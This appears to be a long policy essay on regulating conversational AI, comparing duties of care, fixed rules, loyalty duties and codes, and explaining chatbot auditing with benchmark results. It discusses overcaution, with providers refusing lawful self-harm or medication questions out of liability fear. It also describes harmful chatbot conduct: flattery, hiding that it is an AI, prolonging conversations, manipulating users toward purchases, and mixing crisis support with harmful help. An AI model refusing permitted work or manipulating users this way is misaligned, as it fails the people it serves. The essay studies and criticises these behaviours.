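EFF has long argued that the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act would lead platforms to remove lawful material. For chatbots, the danger is needless refusals. A company might earn two cents from each of a million conversations about self-harm, or $20,000 in total. If one leads to a $5 million claim, the company would have lost far less money by refusing them all, even if most of the others helped someone.

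Companies have already responded to lawsuits in roughly this way. Public Knowledge reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Adam's death, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Character.AI went further and stopped offering open-ended chat to minors.

One reply is that a duty of care can regulate a chatbot's design without regulating the ideas it expresses, as Judge Conway tried to do in *Garcia*. This works well for memory or notifications but badly for sycophancy and simulated empathy, which exist only in the chatbot's words. Requiring a chatbot to flatter users less regulates what it writes, even if the requirement applies equally to every topic and opinion.

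Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment permits such a requirement. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in *Garcia* that a model's output carries its developers' expressive choices. A federal judge in California held in August 2026 that algorithms that predict which content a user will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). However, that ruling concerned feeds, and choosing the next video to show is further from speech than writing a reply.

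Legislators could instead protect particular kinds of speech. The 2025 Senate text of the Kids Online Safety Act would not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for or requesting content. On a social network, this exception separates what a teenager looks for from what the company pushes to her. A chatbot writes almost everything in response to a request, so the same exception could remove most of the duty of care. A chatbot law would need a narrower exception, perhaps for factual health information and crisis support.

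Supporters can also point out that reasonable care includes weighing the good a product does. A company that can show its approach helps most distressed users has a defence in principle, although it may need an expensive trial to establish it. Rejecting a federal duty would not remove the pressure to refuse, because families can already sue for negligence. A statute that treated needless refusals as a risk to assess and reduce could give companies less reason to refuse than they have now.

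## Which form of law fits a conversational assistant

A form of law that suits one conversation with a chatbot can fail in the next, but most of the argument in Congress is about chatbots in general. This section uses four invented conversations to compare a fixed rule with an open duty. The fixed rule resembles the American statutes and requires a provider to show a crisis line when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and keep romantic role-play away from under-18s. The open duty, which resembles the one Fraser and colleagues propose, requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users of any age.

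### Four conversations

A nursing student is writing an essay about paracetamol poisoning and asks what dose damages the liver. She hasn't mentioned suicide, so the fixed rule rightly requires nothing. If she is lying about the essay and is in fact suicidal, the rule doesn't cover her. Legislators could widen the trigger to every question about overdoses, but then many people who don't need a phone number would be shown one. Banning the information would be much worse, because it would also keep the answer from a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets.

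The open duty lets the provider explain the pharmacology to the student, tell the parent to call a poisons service at once, and check on someone whose earlier messages were bleak. But if people can sue over a harmful answer and not over a useless one, the provider has a good reason to refuse all three. A rule could help, since rules can permit as well as forbid. A clause allowing providers to repeat the safety information in a medicine's leaflet would probably do more for the student than a general instruction to be careful.

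The fixed rule would not help a man who, after his wife dies in March, talks to a general-purpose assistant for 40 minutes every night until October. He never reaches three hours, never mentions suicide, and already knows he is talking to an AI. New York's 2025 law, if it covers his assistant, would add a notice at the start of each day's conversation, so by October he would have read more than 200 times that he is talking to an AI.

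He may not need any help. Fraser and colleagues point out that companion chatbots often complement human relationships and support people through loss. The conversations may be doing him good if he still has lunch with his daughter every Sunday, but if he has stopped answering her calls, an open duty gives the provider a reason to notice and respond. The provider might change the chatbot's tone or pace, which Fraser and colleagues would try before blocking anything. The duty works badly if an overcautious provider has the chatbot advise him to see a counsellor every time he mentions his wife. It also protects him only if the legislature counts an adult's dependence as harm, which Australia's apparently hasn't.

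A 15-year-old boy has spent three weeks in a romance with a fictional character when he writes that he wants to die so that they can be together. A fixed rule against romantic roleplay with children applies from the first romantic message, long before the danger is visible, as long as the provider knows or assumes that he is a child. Nobody has to show that the romance harmed him. A requirement to provide a crisis line is less dependable, because he might express the same wish in the language of the story, as Sewell Setzer did when he asked a character about coming home. A provider can also follow the fixed rule badly, by deleting the character mid-scene and giving the boy only a phone number.

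An open duty also covers this conversation, including how the provider ends the romance. Fraser and colleagues see promise in OpenAI's approach, which moves a severely distressed user to a less emotive model and can notify a parent. OpenAI has also proposed involving emergency services when no parent can step in. The ban on romance does more for this boy than the duty would, because it works without anyone having to detect his distress. It will also deny some teenagers a romance they would have enjoyed safely, which is a fairly small loss.

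A 13-year-old starts using an assistant for help with fractions in September. By February she tells it about her day every evening and no longer tells her mother. Every reply is kind, none is romantic, and no session lasts an hour, so the fixed rule misses all of this. California's default setting against memory might help more than any ban, since a chatbot that can't remember earlier conversations is less useful as a confidant. But it might also forget that her classmates are bullying her, unless the provider treats the bullying as a safety matter.

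Under an open duty, the provider should watch for a tutor becoming a child's confidant, because researchers have already described this kind of drift, but harm would be difficult to prove. Even the Australian amendment that Bot Mutiny quotes might not cover the child, since a patient tutor can become a confidant without simulating emotional intimacy. The likely unintended result is a tutor that answers every personal remark, even one about bullying, with a reminder about fractions.

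The two forms also differ in how much they tell the provider before anything goes wrong.

| Conversation | What the provider knows under the fixed rule | What it knows under the open duty |
|---|---|---|
| Student and medicine doses | Which words trigger the crisis line | It must weigh usefulness against risk, but it can't tell how a court would judge a wrong guess |
| Grieving man | It owes him a reminder after three hours and nothing else | Dependence is foreseeable, but nobody has said when comfort becomes harm |
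| Teenager's romance | It must not offer one to under-18s | Much the same, since any regulator would object |
| Homework helper | It has no duty that applies | It should look for drift, but not what to do on finding it |

A regulator can reduce the uncertainty in the right-hand column. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the policy paper that preceded the new law, states that a service will not be liable for individual instances of harmful content, though frequent ones may be evidence of a breach. A provider therefore knows that one bad reply won't make it liable, but it still doesn't know what counts as "frequent". On a service with millions of conversations a day, even a very rare failure happens often.

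### The case for fixed rules

The usual argument for prescription is that it gives fair notice. An engineer can read the ban on romance with minors and build to it. But each legislature writes its own rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape" in the United States. California and New York, for example, have different rules on what a chatbot may remember, so a provider that understands both may still need two products. This is a strong objection to having fifty legislatures write the rules, but a weaker one to prescription itself, because fifty open duties would also vary and companies would find the differences harder to see.

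Fixed rules are also easy to check, at least when they concern settings and notices. But a company with a limited safety budget will spend it on whatever the inspector checks. If the inspector looks only for a reminder and a crisis line, nobody at the company has a legal reason to study what happens to the grieving man. Easy checks leave the regulator more time for difficult investigations, but that helps only if the law also imposes duties that require such investigations.

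Perhaps the best argument for specific rules concerns small or careless companies. Two people running a companion app may not know what reasonable care requires, but they can add a crisis line in an afternoon. If they don't, the regulator can prove it without an expert witness.

Such a floor protects only people who stay on services that obey it. The New York University researchers report in Tech Policy Press that, when American states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. In the month after Britain's checks began, the number of British visitors to non-compliant sites rose sharply. The researchers expect chatbot users to behave similarly, with some moving to models they run on their own computers.

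That evidence comes from pornography sites, which are easier to replace than a character a teenager has known for months. It also counts against any demanding law that some companies ignore, whether a rule or a duty. People leave because of the burden, so an age check or a one-hour limit will drive away more of them than a crisis line will. The objection may therefore defeat strict minimum requirements, but probably not light ones.

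### The case for an open duty

An open duty can cover harms that no legislator thought to list, but a duty to prevent *foreseeable* harm doesn't cover a harm that nobody could have foreseen. *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a chapter of a Parliament of Australia committee report, records the argument that a duty of care can deal with technologies and harms "not yet dreamed of". That argument is wrong if taken literally.

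The duty of care covers harm that legislators missed but the company could have foreseen. This is valuable because the company sees the conversations first. If its records show users in distress after every outage, it can foresee that closing the service will hurt some of them, even if no statute mentions closures.

Supporters add that a duty of care adapts as models change, because its wording can stay the same when a chatbot gains a voice or a longer memory. But someone still has to decide what reasonable care means for the new version, and courts are slow. Garcia's case against Character.AI lasted 15 months and settled before any court had decided what precautions the company should have taken. Until courts decide, companies tend to copy one another. If every competitor's chatbot tells users it missed them, a company can argue that this is normal practice. A court may reject that argument,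 but only after several more models have been released and replaced.

A duty also makes it harder to obey the letter of the law while ignoring its purpose. A provider whose character insists that it is alive can't defend itself by pointing to the required reminder. But companies may replace literal compliance with defensive paperwork, such as commissioning a 200-page assessment that finds their existing design reasonable. Fraser and colleagues, who favour an open duty, accept that all process-based regulation can turn into box-ticking.

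A legislature doesn't have to choose just one form of law. Rys Farthing, quoted in the Parliament of Australia report, told the committee that regulators could look at particular content and users while also examining how platforms "engineer risk". Fraser and colleagues also want both, but for a different reason.

### The argument from power

Fraser and colleagues sort existing measures into three categories. "Locks and blocks" keep children out or stop particular outputs. *Relational* measures deal with how a person's relationship with a chatbot develops, for example by steering a distressed user towards other people. *Accountability* measures let outsiders check on the company, through complaints procedures, annual reports to a regulator, and staff responsible for trust and safety. They think a good law would combine all of these and would still not be enough. Their argument runs roughly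 as follows:

1. Providers gain when users stay and come to rely on a chatbot, while the costs of distress and isolation fall on users, families and public services. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution.
2. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to cultivate intimacy, and they control it for very large numbers of people.
3. Existing laws address particular outputs, features and risks, and leave that power alone.
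4. Many areas of law impose obligations on powerful parties who benefit from the reliance of weaker ones.
5. Providers should therefore owe users a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in their best interests.

The claim about incentives is plausible, but it fits some business models better than others. On a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds to the provider's computing bill and earns nothing unless it makes the user less likely to cancel. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the extra engagement that relationship-seeking models produced had faded by the twentieth session. A provider that sells advertising or paid extras has a more direct reason to keep people talking.

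Even if all the premises are true, they support some obligation, not specifically a duty of care. Governments often deal with pollution through taxes and limits, for example. A legislature worried about power over intimacy could forbid companies to train models on how much time users spend on the product, or let users take an AI companion's memories to a competitor. A duty of care leaves the provider's power intact and requires the provider to use it carefully.

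If a character sulks until lonely users buy a more expensive subscription, the provider has used its power over them, but perhaps nobody has suffered an injury that counts under a duty of care. The obligation to act in users' best interests would cover this case much better, and this half of the proposal therefore provides most of its protection against providers' misuse of power.

An open duty can also be hard to enforce against a powerful company, because someone has to argue about what was reasonable, and the company holds the data, employs the experts and can afford the lawyers. It might prefer that argument to a short ban that leaves it little to dispute. Fraser and colleagues partly answer this problem by keeping the specific rules. They want regulators and companies to develop guidance together, but concede that close cooperation can lead a regulator to adopt the industry's point of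 view.

Fraser and colleagues therefore make a stronger case for adding something to the rules than for adding this particular duty. The cases of the grieving man and the 13-year-old show why an addition is needed. The researchers call the duty a first step and leave its full theory to later work. The paper discloses that one of them, Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with Australia's eSafety Commissioner. That role is relevant to their rating of Australia's code above the American laws, but it doesn't affect their argument about power.

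### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty to act in the client's interests and not exploit the client's trust. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes the same standard for conversational assistants. Its central requirement is loyalty, which forbids the adviser to profit at the client's expense without the client's consent. This differs from a duty of care, which concerns how careful the provider was rather than whose interests it served.

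Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs a system that seems attentive and competent, as an adviser would. Its chatbot would have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as funding from payday lenders if it advises on business loans. The company would also have to keep users' confidences. It could still try to hold their attention, but not in ways that harm their wellbeing.

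A duty of care requires someone to show that the nightly conversations foreseeably harmed the grieving man. Under a duty of loyalty, it might be enough to show that the provider trained the chatbot to prolong the conversations for its own profit and at his expense, even if he never became ill.

A duty of loyalty might also help the nursing student, because a provider that refuses her question only to protect itself from a lawsuit is putting its own interests ahead of hers. She would have no obvious complaint about that under a duty of care.

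Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe loyalty by saying that the company would owe it, which seems right. Another objection is that a loyal chatbot would be overbearing. Erickson replies that it could give someone information about vaping along with a warning, as a good adviser would. Erickson acknowledges that deciding which harms justify a refusal would still take judgement.

The reply on feasibility is less convincing. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices meet fiduciary standards. But a doctor examines one patient at a time and can lose their licence for failing them. A chatbot provider may have hundreds of millions of users and often doesn't know whether a given user is 13 or 60. To work out what is best for that user, the provider would have to learn more about them, which conflicts with its duty to protect their privacy. "Best interests" is also one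 of the phrases in California's design code that the Ninth Circuit found too vague.

Lawyers who bill by the hour are tempted to prolong their work, and the law still expects loyalty from them. Providers that gain from longer conversations face the same temptation, so they can't reasonably say that loyalty is impossible for them.

Some of the most useful parts of the proposal don't need a general duty. A statute could require chatbots to label paid recommendations, and forbid providers from using what users confide for advertising or from rewarding a model for making users reluctant to leave. These would be prescriptive rules that a company could read in advance. The general duty would then matter mainly for conflicts of interest that the statute didn't list.

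### What a code does beside a duty

Companies that face an open duty of either kind will want a code that explains it. How they respond to that code depends largely on its legal effect.

| Effect of the code | If the provider follows it | If the provider departs from it | What this encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The law treats it as complying | It must meet the duty another way | Adopting the listed measures and stopping there |
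| Evidence | It has a good argument but no guarantee | It may have to prove that its alternative was adequate | Following the code, or testing an alternative properly |
| Minimum | It has met only part of the duty | It is in breach | Looking for further risks, and perhaps excessive caution |

Under section 49 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider that takes the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes "is to be treated as complying" with the relevant duty. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* likens this to a "safe harbour". Providers that choose other measures must pay particular regard to free expression and privacy, and Ofcom must consider whether those measures cover all the relevant areas of the service. Departing from a code is not unlawful in itself, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

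The protection that section 49 gives providers that follow the code has a gap that matters for chatbots. It covers the duty to protect children but not the duty to assess risks. A provider within the Act must therefore look for risks whatever the code recommends, but if it finds one that the code doesn't address, it can apparently do nothing about it and still count as having protected children.

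OSA Network's *Volume 2 vs. Volume 4 analysis* criticised Ofcom's proposed codes on similar grounds. Ofcom had identified many features that create risk, but its recommended measures focused on taking down illegal content after it appeared. OSA Network argued that this focus, combined with the safe harbour, left companies with "no incentive" to do more.

Companies might even roll back existing protections, a fear that 5Rights' *Holes not fixed* says Ofcom broadly dismissed. Suppose a provider spends £2 million a year on ten safeguards, and the code recommends only six of them, which cost £1.2 million. It can drop the other four, save £800,000 a year and keep its legal protection. It may keep them anyway for the sake of its users or its reputation, but section 49 gives it no reason to. 5Rights' *The UK's Online Safety Act turns two* calls for Ofcom to judge compliance by whether a service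 reduces harm. That would remove the incentive to cut safeguards, but also much of the certainty that makes the legal protection useful to a small company.

In *Online Safety Bill*, Nash and Felton (2023) criticised the British model before it became law. The bill tried to regulate both content and systems and, in their view, did "neither very well". They wanted platforms to answer for their decisions about design, moderation and governance, since individual users create the content. Fraser and colleagues cite a later article by Nash and Felton when they criticise the British duty.

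The final Act partly meets the criticism because it requires companies to consider the design of their features. The rest of the criticism is stronger for chatbots in one respect, because the provider's own model writes the replies, not another user. But chatbots also blur the distinction between design and content that Nash and Felton rely on, because a regulator can't judge whether a chatbot's design makes it too flattering without reading what it writes. Nash and Felton also warned that over-zealous enforcement could limit what children and teenagers can read, and regulating systems doesn't remove that risk.

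British workplace safety law treats an approved code as evidence. If prosecutors prove that an employer ignored a relevant part of the code, the court treats the related breach of the law as proved unless the employer complied with the law in some other way. Following the code helps the employer but isn't guaranteed to be enough. A similar rule for chatbots would let a provider replace a recommended crisis line with a live transfer to a counsellor if it could show that the transfer worked. The rule would also push a careless provider to follow the code, since it would otherwise have to gather its own proof of compliance.

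Australia's September draft set minimum steps for complying with its duty of care. According to the Australian Government text, a company would have to manage its design features appropriately, assess its risks, and take effective measures to address them. Missing any of these steps would breach the duty, but completing them all would not be enough to comply. The Commissioner could publish guidelines, but the draft gave no immunity to companies that followed them. The final law seems to keep this structure. Telecompaper reports that it sets minimum safety standards and also requires services to address their own risks. The Policymaker's *The dangers of pluralisation* (2024) had urged Australia to learn from Britain's experience and adopt a single duty.

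Suppose the homework helper's provider follows a code that recommends a crisis line, three-hour reminders and no romance with minors. Its records then show that thousands of 13-year-olds who came for help with fractions now confide in the chatbot every night. If following the code shields the provider from liability, it can record the risk and carry on. If following the code is only evidence of reasonable care, a court would still have to decide what reasonable care required, because the code doesn't address this risk. If the code is a minimum, the provider clearly has to consider doing more, but it has no guidance on what to do. It might test a chatbot that encourages children to talk to their parents, or it might simply ban children.

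Ofcom could respond by adding a measure to its code, but not quickly. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it must consult, send the draft to the minister, and wait up to 40 days while Parliament considers it. The new code takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. Even without the consultation, this takes about two months, or longer if Parliament goes into recess. Only minor amendments can skip these steps.

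Ofcom may have a better option under the existing Act. OSA Network points out that the Act's definition of "measures" doesn't require the codes to list specific steps, so Ofcom could describe outcomes instead. If a code recommended that providers find out whether children are coming to depend on a chatbot and reduce that dependence, a provider could no longer qualify for the shield by installing a reminder.

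## Auditing a chatbot with test conversations

A test conversation is a scripted or simulated dialogue that an auditor uses to check how a chatbot behaves. A reminder is easy to check, but to find out whether a chatbot encourages children to depend on it, an auditor has to talk to it. The auditor has to do this more than once because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.

### From a legal rule to a test

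California's SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging children from taking breaks. An auditor first has to define that behaviour so that a grader can recognise it. Suppose a girl writes that she has to go to bed. "Sleep well" passes, and "Already? I'll be so lonely" fails. "Before you go, are you safe tonight?" also delays her, but it is the right question if she has just mentioned hurting herself. By writing cases like these into the grading instructions, the auditor settles questions that the legislature left open.

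Graders can miss serious failures if their instructions are too narrow. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on Transluce's evaluation, reports that chatbots increasingly combine support and harmful help in a single reply. A grader told to check only for a crisis line would pass a reply that gives the number and then drafts a suicide note.

Next, the auditor invents users and situations. The simulated users in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) each have one of four levels of suicide risk and one of three levels of openness about it, because a chatbot that responds well to a plain statement may still miss a hint. For the bedtime rule, an auditor might combine four children of different ages and moods with five reasons for leaving. Running each of these 20 scenarios 15 times gives 300 conversations.

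Some test scenarios need only one message and one reply. For longer ones, the auditor needs a source for the user's later messages. A fixed script sends every chatbot the same messages but can't adapt them to the chatbot's replies. A second language model can play the user and respond to those replies, though perhaps not as a person would. Auditors can also reuse messages from real transcripts, but people wrote those to a different chatbot.

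People can grade 300 conversations, but an auditor with 50,000 will need a model to do most of the grading. To find out whether the grades are reliable, the auditor has several graders mark the same replies independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 10 replies out of 100, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90% of the replies, yet they would have agreed on 82% by flagging 10 each at random. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

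κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call anything above about 0.6 substantial.

Finally, the auditor reports a failure rate and its uncertainty. If 30 of the 300 conversations fail, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14% if the runs are independent.

### EUDAIMONIA

For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a design code for conversational AI and built a benchmark, or standard test, to measure how often models break it. They released the benchmark in May 2026 and have since added models from September.

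To write the code, Huang and colleagues held two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and asked which chatbot habits worried them most. They took the answers to trust-and-safety staff at several leading AI companies, who described failures they had seen in use. They also drew on older research into human relationships, which links liking and attachment to self-disclosure, returned emotion, agreement and flattery, all of which the code restricts. They disclose that some of the input came from lawyers involved in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

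The code has three principles, and the benchmark checks nine requirements under them.

| Principle | What the model should not do |
|---|---|
| Be upfront about not being human | Use slang or hesitation to seem human; write "we" as if it were a person; fail to disclose that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person |
| Protect relationships between people | Invent a personal life; express emotions; go along with wrong or questionable claims; flatter; offer itself in place of other people |
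| Control effects on how people use it | Prolong the conversation, or encourage return visits, beyond what the user asked for |

These are defaults, so an informed adult can still ask for role-play. The code also covers notifications and time limits, but the benchmark leaves them out because nobody can judge them from a reply.

The benchmark's grading instructions are much more specific than most statutes. They list "I'm here whenever you need me" as a tactic for prolonging use, unless the user has asked for a companion. Whether similar words break California's rule against encouraging emotional reliance depends on the user. The benchmark's rule is easier to apply, but it may be wrong for someone in crisis. Judd and Vaz (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, treat it as a fault when a model becomes less likely to invite further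 conversation as signs of suicide risk increase. A company that trained its model never to make such invitations might score better on the benchmark but worse on Judd and Vaz's evaluation.

The test messages come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. Huang and colleagues started with 1.4 million English opening messages. A small model picked out casual conversations in which ChatGPT's reply seemed to break a requirement, and two stronger models checked its choices. Removing duplicates left 322 messages. The researchers added 647 more by having models rewrite near-misses to make a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone the same. The rewrites were convincing enough that seven people who tried to pick the real message from a pair were right only 29% of the time, well below chance.

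Three older models then answered all 969 messages. If at least one of them broke a requirement when answering a message, that requirement became a check for that message. This produced 3,147 checks, each of which some model had already failed. Violation rates on this benchmark are useful for comparing models, but a rate of 14% doesn't mean that 14% of a chatbot's everyday replies break the code.

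Huang and colleagues tested 26 models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba. Each model replied once to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies. The researchers also gave 16 models 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one was not. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Opening checks violated | Opening messages with any violation | Checks violated in longer conversations |
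|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 64.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 55.6% | 79.5% | 67.0% |

xAI's models went from the worst result, 67.3% for Grok-3, to the best in 19 months. A company can therefore change this behaviour quickly, but general progress in AI doesn't seem to do it automatically. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are more capable than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks and violate more checks. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before replying made almost no difference.

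Models did worst at disclosing that they are AI to users who treat them as people, and at not offering themselves as substitutes for other people. Across all 26 models, the violation rate was 63% on each. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the disclosure checks. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but its violation rate on disclosure was 16.3 percentage points higher. An audit that reported only the total would not have shown this decline on a requirement that several laws share.

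Every model tested on both single replies and longer conversations did worse in the longer conversations, partly because each one contained more replies that could fail. Claude Opus 4.6's violation rate more than doubled. A regulator who relied on single replies would have thought it about as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

Grok-4.7's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the opening messages is too large to be explained by sampling error. With 969 messages, the 95% interval for the share with any violation is roughly 29% to 35% for Grok-4.7 and 38% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra. The order of the top two is less certain for the longer conversations. There are only 229 of them, and the intervals overlap, at about 33% to 45% for Grok-4.7 and 41% to 54% for GPT-6 Astra.

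Grading adds another kind of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with six human graders 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as the graders agreed with one another (88.9%, kappa 0.76). A second study that looked at each requirement separately found a larger gap on flattery, where two people agreed 90% of the time but the model agreed with people only 70% of the time. Judging whether praise is deserved is hard to automate, which matters because California and New York both restrict flattery.

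Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same replies. All three graders ranked the models in nearly the same order but gave different rates. For tactics that prolong use, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3% of replies and GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3%. A law that set a maximum violation rate would therefore also have to specify the grader, or companies would choose a lenient one.

When the researchers paraphrased 18 messages without changing their meaning, the verdict flipped in 22% of comparisons. Flips in each direction were almost equally common, so they should mostly cancel out across hundreds of messages, but a verdict on one message is weak evidence.

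Huang and colleagues' benchmark measures behaviour that other research links to risk. They don't claim that a single violation harms anyone, and measuring harm would require following users over time. The longer conversations stop at five turns, and ChatGPT wrote the earlier replies, so they don't show where the model being tested would have taken the conversation. WildChat excludes conversations that its creators identified as coming from minors, so the benchmark shows little about how a model treats a 13-year-old, although most of the new laws are about children.

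### Two tests of conversations about distress

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a chatbot recommends a crisis line. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, then turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

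The chatbots recommended help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01 because it nearly always stopped after the first refusal. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer version persisted less.

It isn't obvious which of these chatbots is safer. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2% of them. Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which EUDAIMONIA would count against them. Suicide-prevention training recommends finding out what stops the person from seeking help, but few chatbots did this. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 asked about it. Nepal and colleagues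 say nobody has yet tested which response works best, so their study can't set a standard for how often a chatbot should persist.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a model to play the user and instructed it to provoke failures. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things the user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

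The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and faster with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with those who had depression. The chatbots showed much less of it with simulated users who had no vulnerability. Replies that would support most people were harmful when they reinforced a particular user's problem. The chatbots were mostly from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the test design directly addresses harm that depends on the user.

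It also shows how hard such replies are to grade. When 27 clinicians scored individual exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians' scores was only 0.41, and the correlation between a clinician's scores and the model grader's was 0.49. The model was about as reliable as another clinician, but an auditor deciding whether a particular reply broke the law needs better agreement than that.

| | EUDAIMONIA | Nepal and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
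|---|---|---|---|
| Tests per chatbot | 969 messages, plus 229 longer conversations for 16 models | 150 conversations | 90 conversations |
| Who writes the user's messages | Real users, with some rewritten by models | The researchers, in a fixed script | A model trying to provoke failures |
| Length | One to five turns | About 16 replies on average | Up to ten turns |
| Best suited to | Comparing habits across models | Testing one situation precisely | Finding which users are at risk |

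### How many clean runs are enough

If an auditor runs the bedtime test 300 times and the chatbot never fails, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same bound.

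To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs. That is feasible for short automated conversations but very expensive if people have to read them.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is high for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 1% would mean 12,000 failures a week, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 120.

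The arithmetic also depends on each run being a fresh sample of what users do. The 300 bedtime runs are 20 scenarios repeated 15 times. If a chatbot always behaves the same way within a scenario, the auditor has learned about only 20 cases, and the upper bound is about 14%. The right upper bound is probably between 1% and 14%. Extra repeats help to catch occasional failures in those scenarios, but not failures in scenarios that nobody thought to write.

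Rare failures are hard to grade for the same reason that distress is hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations and a model grader wrongly flags 1% of good replies. Then 30,000 runs will produce about three real failures and 300 false alarms, so a person has to check every flag. If the grader also misses a fifth of real failures, the auditor needs 37,500 clean runs to support the same claim.

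Auditors can save effort by concentrating on situations where failure is likely, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did. This is a good way to find problems, but auditors can't multiply the resulting failure rate by a company's number of users to estimate how many will encounter a failure, because most users aren't trying to provoke the chatbot.

### Why a chatbot may behave differently in use

Simulated users are often easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users cooperated too readily, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the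 best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

Simulated users also write too much. In a test of search assistants, *AutoSim* (2026) found that they averaged 37.5 words a message, compared with 12.8 for real people. A teenager who types "idk just tired of everything" gives a chatbot much less information than a simulated one who describes her symptoms in full sentences. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people. None of these studies involved people in crisis, the most important case, so it is unclear how large the gap is for them.

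Data from real users can narrow the gap. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent anonymised patterns to Transluce, which used them to make its simulated users more realistic. For *RealityTest*, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), about 750 people in 49 countries supplied 3,152 questions they would use to find out whether they were talking to an AI. AISI found that only 31% asked directly. A test of New York's disclosure rule that always used the question "Are you an AI?" would miss most of the ways people raise the subject.

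An audit may also test something other than the product people use. Huang et al. and Nepal et al. sent messages straight to the models, without the standing instructions, filters and memory that a consumer app adds. An app's filters might catch a bad reply, but a companion app's instructions to be affectionate might cause one. Memory is harder to reproduce, because the 13-year-old who confides in her homework helper in February has been talking to it since September. An auditor could give test accounts a long history, but would have to invent months of plausible conversation. Borges and Gill (2026) suggest in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that names and other persistent features may also make people treat the same model more like a person, but their evidence is one builder's experience and twelve interviews.

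Results go out of date quickly. Six of the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested came out during the month of the study. A provider can also change an app's instructions overnight without releasing a new model, so an auditor should record the exact version and settings and repeat the test after changes.

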